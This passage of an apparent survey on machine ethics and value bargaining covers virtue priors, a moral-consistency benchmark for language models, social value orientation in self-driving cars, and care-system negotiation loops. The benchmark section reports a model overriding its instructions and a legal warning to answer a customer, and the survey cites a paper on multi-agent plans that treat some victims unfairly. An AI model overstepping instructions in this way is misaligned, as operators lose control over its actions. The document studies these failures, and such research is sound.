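The first part needs good examples to learn from. Stenseke notes that people disagree about who is a moral exemplar, and that an imitator will be only as good as the exemplars it copies. Ghasemi and Crowley answer that imperfect exemplars can give the agent a rough direction, which it then refines through interaction.

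A small calculation shows how the third part works and where it falls short. In the method they describe, the agent maximizes its expected reward minus λ times the squared distance between its action probabilities and the template's. Suppose the template tells the truth 90 per cent of the time, lying earns 1 and telling the truth earns 0. If p is the probability of telling the truth, the agent maximizes

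(1 − p) − λ·(p − 0.9)²,

which gives p = 0.9 − 1/(2λ), or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 5, the agent tells the truth 80 per cent of the time. If the reward for lying rises to 3, this falls to 60 per cent.

The virtue prior is therefore another set point, for how often the agent tells the truth. It doesn't determine which occasions call for the truth, and a large enough temptation pulls the agent away from it. An honest person can judge when the truth is called for and tells it despite the temptation. Designers could make the template depend on the situation, but Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that good templates are hard to create for complex problems.

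They also propose an overall controller. It first blocks actions that break absolute safety rules, then decides whether the situation calls for a virtue-based policy or one that maximizes good outcomes. That decision would require most of the practical wisdom, and they hope agents can learn to make it through social interaction. They report no experiments but propose useful tests, such as checking whether an agent's habits persist when its partners change or its incentives are reversed. They also ask whether all this guidance must eventually be reduced to a single reward, as it already is in the formula above.

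### Do language models have a stable character?

Any stable character requires some consistency, which researchers can test without deciding which values are correct. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, define four conditions:

- Verdict stability: rewording a situation without changing anything morally relevant does not change the choice.
- Monotonicity: as one kind of stake rises, the rate of choosing an option moves in one direction or stays the same, without swinging back.
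- Decisiveness: the model makes nearly the same choice every time. If it picks an option at rate p, the score is 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over levels of the stakes. A coin toss scores 0 and a 90 per cent rate scores 0.64.
- Pareto viability: when everyone involved prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model chooses it. If it does so at rate c, the score is 2c − 1.

They tested nine language models in three scripted scenarios, each ending in a choice between two options. In the first, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In the second, a support agent can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks about its data policy, and the agent is supposed to link to the policy instead of answering.

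Each scenario had five wordings and five levels of stakes. In one, the stakes ranged from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a nearby school. The researchers ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. They also added information that made one option clearly right and ran each of those versions 20 times, which brought the total to 10,500 runs per model. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the four conditions, so a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero.

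| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Largest shift from rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
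| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios, and a high score in one scenario did not predict a high score in another. When the wording changed but the stakes did not, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from almost never choosing an option to almost always choosing it. Models rarely switched back and forth as the stakes rose, but in the data-policy scenario, the choices of six of the nine were close to random.

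Firmness also caused failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently answered the customer's question about the data policy, often even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. When one option in this scenario was clearly right, the model chose it only about 72 per cent of the time. In Aristotle's terms, it had a firm disposition towards openness but lacked the practical wisdom to see when not to act on it.

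Libert and colleagues conclude that language-model agents are not currently the kind of thing to which alignment can meaningfully apply. Three scripted scenarios, run on models that newer ones may surpass, are too little evidence for so strong a conclusion. Low decisiveness is also not always a fault. The researchers designed the dilemmas so that both choices were defensible, and someone who finds two options on a par may reasonably pick either. The effect of rewording is more serious. A model that reliably chooses one option under one wording and the other under another is responding to something that should not matter, rather than treating the options as equally good.

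Passing the test would not show that a model is virtuous, since a consistently callous agent could score well on the dilemmas. Libert and colleagues also advise against using the scores as a reward in training. A model may be able to raise three of the four scores most easily by holding one firm preference, so training on them could teach it to follow rigid rules with a few explicit exceptions instead of responding to the situation.

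## Running bargaining and control together in real environments

A bargain gives the care system a target, and feedback control keeps the system near it. Together they form a loop with five steps:

1. Estimate: the system infers how the resident and her daughter rate each monitoring level, and what each would have if they failed to agree.
2. Bargain: it uses these estimates to compute Nash's solution, which becomes the target m*.
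3. Control: every day it moves the actual monitoring level m towards m*.
4. Measure: it records the monitoring level, falls and complaints.
5. Renegotiate: from time to time it updates its estimates and returns to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat daily, while the whole loop may take months. The closest real systems run only parts of this loop. Most of them are in traffic, where people constantly settle small conflicts without speaking.

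### Vehicles that estimate how selfish other drivers are

A car can join a crowded motorway only if somebody lets it in. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, designed a self-driving car that estimates each nearby driver's social value orientation. This measure from psychology describes how a person weighs someone else's reward against her own. It is an angle φ, and the driver maximizes

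cos(φ) · (own reward) + sin(φ) · (other driver's reward).

At an angle φ of 0°, a driver cares only about herself, at 45° equally about herself and the other driver, and at 90° only about the other driver. Suppose letting a car in reduces her reward by 1 and increases the other driver's by 2. She lets the car in if 2 sin(φ) is greater than cos(φ), which happens when φ is above about 27°.

At each time step, the car predicts the path another driver would take for each possible angle and picks the angle whose predicted path best matches the one she actually takes. It then computes a Nash equilibrium of all the drivers' paths and follows its own path in that equilibrium. The designers choose the car's angle.

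Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on a Californian highway. Compared with a baseline model that treated other cars as obstacles that stay in their lanes, modelling the drivers as selfish players reduced the squared error in predicted positions by 5 per cent. Giving each driver the best constant angle reduced it by 18 per cent, and updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25 per cent. These results support the model as a way to predict human drivers, but the self-driving car drove only in simulation.

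Later work has changed what the car estimates and how it uses the estimate. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) separates a driver's social value orientation from her personal priorities. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) points out that a single angle for this orientation cannot distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little even about themselves. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats people's orientation as unknown and relying on their kindness as unsafe. Its vehicles learn to influence human drivers for the good of the group, which makes those drivers part of what the system controls.

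*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how people coordinate in a computer game where one player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. A player earns 50 points for crossing first and loses points for changing speed. In a collision, the vehicle loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150. In 3,456 games between 96 participants, the best results came when the outcome was clear early, the player with the advantage went first, and the two players' angles added up to about 90°. A sum below 90° meant both players were racing, and a sum above 90° meant both were holding back.

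Five language models coordinated poorly with recorded human players. Telling the models to avoid risk reduced collisions but made them too timid. Giving them the three principles improved all five. The researchers then trained a small, fast model on these principles. When it played live with people, it scored nearly four times as much as a baseline strategy and 43 per cent more than pairs of humans.

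This is good evidence for smoother coordination, but smooth coordination can be one-sided, because the angles also add up to 90° if one player always yields and the other never does. Even from equal starting positions, the vehicle was more likely to go first. It also had less to lose in a crash, so a model that learns to respect its advantage is learning to respect bargaining power.

Agreement plays a larger part in *Sharing is Caring* (Buckman et al., 2019). Vehicles at an intersection start in first-come, first-served order and can swap places when the swap improves overall traffic and is acceptable given their social value orientations. A vehicle's original place in the queue thus works much like a disagreement point.

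### Robots that share control with a person

When a person and a robot move the same object, each one's push affects what the other should do next. Engineers model this as a differential game, in which the players act continuously on a changing state and each tries to minimize their own cost. A single moment of such a game shows why the parties should agree on a target beforehand.

Suppose the resident uses a motorized walking frame. She wants to walk at speed 1, and the frame's designers consider 0.6 safe. Her push h and the motor's push r add up to the speed v. Each side minimizes the squared distance from its own target plus a small cost of effort:

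- resident: (v − 1)² + 0.1h²
- frame: (v − 0.6)² + 0.1r²

In equilibrium, she pushes forward with 2.38 and the motor pulls back with 1.62, so the frame moves at 0.76. If they agreed on that speed beforehand, each could push forward with 0.38, and her total cost would fall from 0.62 to 0.07 and the frame's from 0.29 to 0.04. They would also stop working against each other if they cared about each other's costs. If both had an angle of 45°, they would push forward equally hard and move at 0.78. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) studies this effect in two-player games with quadratic costs like these.

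In *Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (2019), Yanan Li, Etienne Burdet and colleagues combined such a game with a program that estimates a person's control strategy from their movements. In simulations and experiments with people, the robot identified the person's strategy and the interaction remained stable. This work covers estimation, control and measurement, but responding optimally to a person's pushes does not establish whether they accept the robot's target.

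### Traffic lights that take votes

In *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) come closer to settling a conflict of values. They simulated traffic lights where two one-way roads cross. Stopping and starting causes emissions, so a designer might train the lights to minimize stops. Lights trained this way never changed, so cars on one road never stopped, and cars on the other stopped once and waited forever.

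The researchers therefore trained one network to minimize stops and another to minimize waiting time. Every five seconds, approaching drivers vote for one of these objectives. Each network estimates the future reward Q of keeping or switching the lights, and a function called softmax rescales its two estimates to add up to 1:

q(switch) = e^Q(switch) / (e^Q(switch) + e^Q(keep)).

The system weights each network's rescaled scores by its objective's share of the votes, adds them up, and takes the action with the higher total. Under an alternative majority rule, only the winning objective counts.

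Each simulation ran the lights for an hour and was repeated 100 times at each of six traffic levels. Half the drivers favoured each objective. Proportional voting avoided the endless red light and generally did better than majority voting. Korecki and colleagues also trained single networks on combined rewards. In light traffic, a network trained on the product of the two measures beat proportional voting on stops and waits. In heavy traffic, voting matched the better of these networks on each measure.

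Even after the rescaling, the decision can depend on the units used. Suppose 70 per cent of drivers vote for fewer stops, and the network for stops scores keeping the lights at 0.55 and switching them at 0.45. Switching would save six seconds of waiting. If the network for waiting counts in seconds, switching gets a total of 0.61 and the lights change. If it counts in minutes, switching gets 0.47 and the lights don't change. Nash's rule would avoid this problem, but it needs a fallback for each group of drivers, which the voting scheme doesn't have.

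The drivers' preferences were also fixed, and the votes changed only because different cars approached. The experiment therefore did not test how the lights would handle people whose preferences change in response to the lights. A care system that serves the same two women for years has to handle such changes.

### Reliance weakens a fallback

Nash's rule set monitoring at 0.27 when the resident could live with her sister, and at 0.39 when the care home was her only alternative. Relying on the care system can leave the care home as her only alternative. She visits her sister less, and eventually her sister lets the spare room to a lodger. The resident's fallback then drops from 0.5 to 0.2, although her utility function has not changed.

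The process can reinforce itself if heavier monitoring causes more reliance. Suppose the part of her fallback above 0.2 shrinks by a fraction m between yearly reviews, so that at m = 0.27 she loses 27 per cent of that part each year.

| Yearly review | Resident's fallback | Monitoring under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| First | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.35 | 0.33 |
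| Third | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.39 |

Safeguards against changing people's preferences would miss this drift because her preferences don't change. Each review would also look fair, since both women do better than they would with their current fallbacks.

One remedy is to keep using the fallback the resident would have had without the system, much as Gauthier's constraint would. With the fallback fixed at 0.5, monitoring stays at 0.27, which still gives her daughter more than the care home would. But the sister's room is no longer available, so the fixed fallback protects the resident only if someone enforces it. It may also be unfair to her daughter if the room would have become unavailable anyway, for instance because the sister fell ill. Paying for regular stays with the sister is a more robust remedy because it preserves the real alternative.

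Researchers could test this by giving the same care system to two randomly chosen groups of residents and funding such stays for only one group. Every six months, they would ask both groups to rate the same list of living arrangements, and they would check which ones were still available to each group. Reliance has shifted the bargain if the groups' ratings stay alike but the unfunded group ends up with fewer alternatives and more monitoring.

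### How often to renegotiate

Frequent reviews can make a loop unstable if the parties react before they have felt the effect of the last change. Suppose the target is 0.1 too high and a change takes four weeks to affect how the resident feels. Suppose also that each review corrects the target by the full error she reports. With a review every four weeks, the first one removes the error. With weekly reviews, the first four all respond to the original complaint and leave the target 0.3 too low. Later reviews overcorrect the other way, and by the ninth week the target is 0.6 too high. If the right level is 0.39, the target is then 0.99, which means almost constant surveillance.

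With weekly reviews and a four-week lag, the target settles if each review corrects less than about 44 per cent of the reported error. Reviewing less often also lets the target settle, but the system then enforces an outdated agreement for longer. Suppose monitoring starts to bother the resident 50 per cent more, as in the section on feedback. Her utility is 0.41 at the old target of 0.39, and a new bargain would lower the target to 0.28 and raise her utility to 0.57. With yearly reviews, she could wait almost twelve months for that new bargain.

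A reasonable compromise is to wait at least as long between ordinary reviews as a change takes to show its effect, but to allow temporary adjustments in an emergency. Computing power also matters when the loop has to be fast. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) notes that solving for an equilibrium requires long computations, and a car approaching a pedestrian may not have time for them.

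Simulated traffic lights would be an easy first test. Korecki and colleagues suggest modelling drivers whose preferences change with experience. Researchers could add such drivers to the simulation, delay their reactions, and vary the time between votes from five seconds to several minutes. If the explanation above is right, very frequent votes should make the lights swing between objectives, and very rare ones should leave drivers stuck with a choice they no longer support.

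### Values, beliefs or tactics

The resident might cover the hallway sensor because she dislikes being watched, because she wrongly believes it records her conversations, or because the annual review is next week and she wants to look more upset than she is. The system should monitor her less in the first case, explain what the sensor records in the second, and leave its target unchanged in the third.

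The tactic would work. If she convinces the system that monitoring bothers her 50 per cent more than it does, Nash's rule lowers monitoring from 0.39 to 0.28, just as it would if monitoring really bothered her that much. This raises her true utility from 0.61 to 0.72 and lowers her daughter's from 0.63 to 0.53.

Driving data contain the same ambiguity. In one merge from Schwarting and colleagues' data, a driver appears selfish at first, becomes more considerate within a few seconds and lets another car in, then appears selfish again and closes the gap. Her character is unlikely to have changed twice in that time. She may have seemed selfish at first because she hadn't yet noticed the other car, for instance.

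A driver's mistaken beliefs can also look like selfishness. In the earlier example, a driver with an angle above 27° let a car in because she would lose 1 and the other driver would gain 2. If she thinks the other driver would gain only 1, she lets the car in only if her angle is above 45°. At 35° she doesn't let it in, and a car that assumes she knows the true benefit will conclude that her angle is below 27°.

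In Tzeng and Dignum's example of tactics concealing a value, an employee who cares about transparency withholds information from a client during a negotiation because her manager asks her to. They argue that people often make such short-term compromises and return to their values later, so a system that watches only the negotiation will misjudge her. Korecki and colleagues' voting scheme could instead mistake a tactical vote for a change in values. They imagine drivers on the blocked road losing interest in sustainability and voting for shorter waits, but these drivers may have changed their values or may just want a green light. Korecki and colleagues argue that misreporting is no problem with only two options, but this assumes that drivers vote for what is best for everybody. A driver who wants a green light for herself gains by voting for whichever objective gives her one.

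More observations of the same kind will not distinguish between these explanations. The system has to vary what people believe and what they can gain. For example, researchers could randomly assign residents to receive a demonstration of what the sensor records, a promise that nothing they do this month will affect the next review, or both.

| Result | Likely reason for covering the sensor |
|---|---|
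| Residents stop after the demonstration | A mistaken belief |
| Residents stop when the month doesn't count | Tactics |
| Residents continue in every group | A value |

The test works only if residents believe the promise, so the people who run the reviews must never see that month's data. The test identifies the main reasons across a group, though any one resident may have several.

### When guarantees fail in combination

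Some guarantees fail when bargaining and control are combined. For example, an assistance game gives the resident an incentive to teach the machine honestly, but that incentive disappears once the machine also bargains on behalf of the resident's daughter.

Renegotiation can also break the guarantee of a barrier filter, which is only that a system already below the cap will stay below it. Suppose monitoring is at 0.39 under a cap of 0.40, and a new agreement lowers the cap to 0.30. With α = 0.5, as in the section on feedback, the filter halves the excess each day, so monitoring falls to 0.345, then 0.32, then 0.31. Monitoring stays above the resident's new cap throughout, although the filter works as designed.

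Switching between two stable controllers can even produce an unstable system. Suppose the care system controls both the sensors and the number of carer visits. Under agreement A, staff make up for wrong visit numbers by changing the sensors:

- next sensor error = 0.5 · (sensor error) + 2 · (visit error)
- next visit error = 0.5 · (visit error)

Agreement B is the reverse, so staff make up for sensor errors by changing the visits. Under either agreement alone, all errors eventually die away. But if the agreements alternate daily, starting with B, a sensor error of 1 becomes 0.5, 4.25, 2.1 and then 19 over four days. If each agreement lasts at least five days before a switch, the errors die away. Engineers who tested each agreement separately would not have found the problem.

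Similar failures may occur among several AI agents. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that organize medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. All four want to deliver aid effectively, but the governments favour their own citizens and the company wants to save money. The agents could therefore agree on a plan that delivers the aid but treats some victims unfairly. This position paper reports no experiments, but it calls for simulations and benchmarks to test how agents behave together.

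Designers can reduce the risk by limiting the negotiation to agreements, and transitions between them, that engineers have tested in the complete system. To test whether this is enough, researchers could simulate a household and run the estimator, the bargaining rule and the controller first separately and then together, with the same falls, staff changes and false reports in each run. Breaches that occur only in the joint runs would show which of one component's assumptions another violates.

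### What refining one's values does to a bargain

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the best formal argument that learning, which has so far caused trouble for bargaining, can also help it. The paper studies value refinement, which means dividing an option into more specific versions and working out what each is worth. Suppose the resident rates "more monitoring" at 0.5. On reflection, she distinguishes a camera from a floor sensor that detects falls, and finds that the camera is worth 0.2 to her and the sensor 0.8. The average is still 0.5, but she can now choose the sensor.

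London and Mohseni prove that refining her best option before choosing always raises her expected utility under two conditions. She must think it possible that the versions differ in value. She must also satisfy a reflection principle, under which the value she gives an option now equals the value she expects to give it after reflection:

U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two versions, and q is the probability that she gets the first if she chooses A without specifying which. The higher of two unequal utilities is always above their average, so being able to choose between the versions raises her expected utility. The proof assumes that reflection doesn't itself lower her utility.

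They also show that refinement can reveal an option that is better on two conflicting values, so nobody has to weigh one against the other. A floor sensor, for example, might be both safer and more private than a camera. But the theorem guarantees only a positive probability of finding such an option, and it assumes that the person's beliefs allow for one.

The bargaining example involves an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. At first they can only argue over how much of it each gets. Then they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Suppose each gives a weight of 0.8 to the part they prefer and 0.2 to the other, and the value of each part is the square root of the share they receive. Splitting the orange in half gives each a utility of 0.71. Nash's rule now gives the arborist most of the seeds and the baker most of the rind, which raises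 each one's utility to 0.82.

London and Mohseni's general theorem covers two parties with the same initial preferences and equal, fixed disagreement points. Both know the structure of the game and satisfy the reflection principle, but they may turn out to weight the parts differently. Under these conditions, both expect a higher payoff under Nash's rule after refinement. A corollary is that the expected gains are larger when the parties' weights are less correlated.

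However, the proof wrongly assumes that Nash's rule never makes either party worse off when more agreements become possible. In the business partners example from the section on bargaining solutions, one partner lost 5 when a new opportunity appeared.

The gap matters for the theorem itself. Suppose neither person can use more than half of the seeds, while the value of the rind is proportional to the share. Before refining, both expect to care equally about the two parts, so half an orange gives each ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. They then learn their true weights, and the two cases in the table are equally likely.

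| What they discover | Arborist's weight on rind | Baker's weight on rind | Arborist's utility | Baker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both care more about the rind | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Both care more about the seeds | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Average | | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The arborist expects to lose by refining. In the second case, half the seeds is already worth 0.7 to the arborist, so Nash's rule gives the baker almost all the rind. The theorem requires the value of each part to keep rising, by less and less, as an agent gets more of it. These values don't quite do that, but rounding the curves slightly would meet the requirement and barely change the averages.

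The parties can prevent the loss by using the original even split as the disagreement point when they renegotiate. Neither then gets less than the even split would give them, and by the reflection principle both expect that split to be worth 0.75. Refining therefore cannot lower either party's expected payoff, and both gain whenever it reveals a trade that suits them both.

The argument fails for a care system when its assumptions don't hold. If the resident's fallback gets worse while the parties explore their options, the disagreement points aren't fixed, and she may lose more from the weaker fallback than she gains from the better options. The reflection principle is reasonable for her own thinking, but it fails if the care system leads the conversation and aims to get her to accept more sensors, because she should then expect to rate them higher afterward. An experiment could test how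 prior discussion affects bargains by having pairs of people negotiate over a divisible package. Some pairs would first discuss why they want its parts, while others would spend the same time on an unrelated task. The researchers would compare Nash's rule with and without the even split as a fallback, and count how often one person ends up worse off.

### Who decides when to reopen a bargain?

London and Mohseni also derive a rule for when to stop refining. If each further round is expected to help less than the one before, the person should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least as large as the burden it imposes. Suppose successive conversations about the sensors would raise the resident's expected utility by 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02, while the time and worry of each would lower it by 0.03. She should have two conversations, for a net gain of 0.06.

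The same comparison could help schedule reviews, but somebody has to estimate the gain from each one. If the resident has stopped inviting friends because the sensors embarrass her, the loop's measurements may not reveal it. Her monitoring level is on target and she has not complained, so the estimated gain from a review is close to zero. A carer who notices that her friends no longer visit can see a reason to talk. The stopping rule also assumes that the gains keep falling, but they may rise again after a long quiet period because her life changes.

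Choosing the disagreement point also takes judgement. Using the existing agreement protects both women when they have discovered new options, but it can give one of them a veto when circumstances have changed. If monitoring now bothers the resident more, any reduction from 0.39 would make her daughter worse off than under the old agreement, so her daughter could block it. Someone has to decide whether the women are looking for a better deal or correcting one that has become unfair, and often they are doing both.

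Judgement can also mean delaying a negotiation. A rule that reopens the bargain after every fall would make the resident negotiate while she is frightened and may be unable to live anywhere else. Her daughter would probably get far more monitoring than the two would have agreed on a month earlier. A carer with practical wisdom might add a temporary sensor, set a date for removing it, and postpone the negotiation until the resident has recovered. Designers could write this delay into the rules, but they would have to anticipate each such case.

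Despite these arguments, human discretion may not work better overall, since a carer may be tired, biased or employed by the daughter. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning households to fixed review dates, automatic triggers, or an independent mediator who may call or postpone a review. Outside interviewers would record concerns that nobody had raised, and after a year both parties would judge whether each review came too early, too late or at the right time. If mediators' reviews miss as many concerns as reviews on fixed dates, and are no better timed, fixed dates are preferable because they are simpler.
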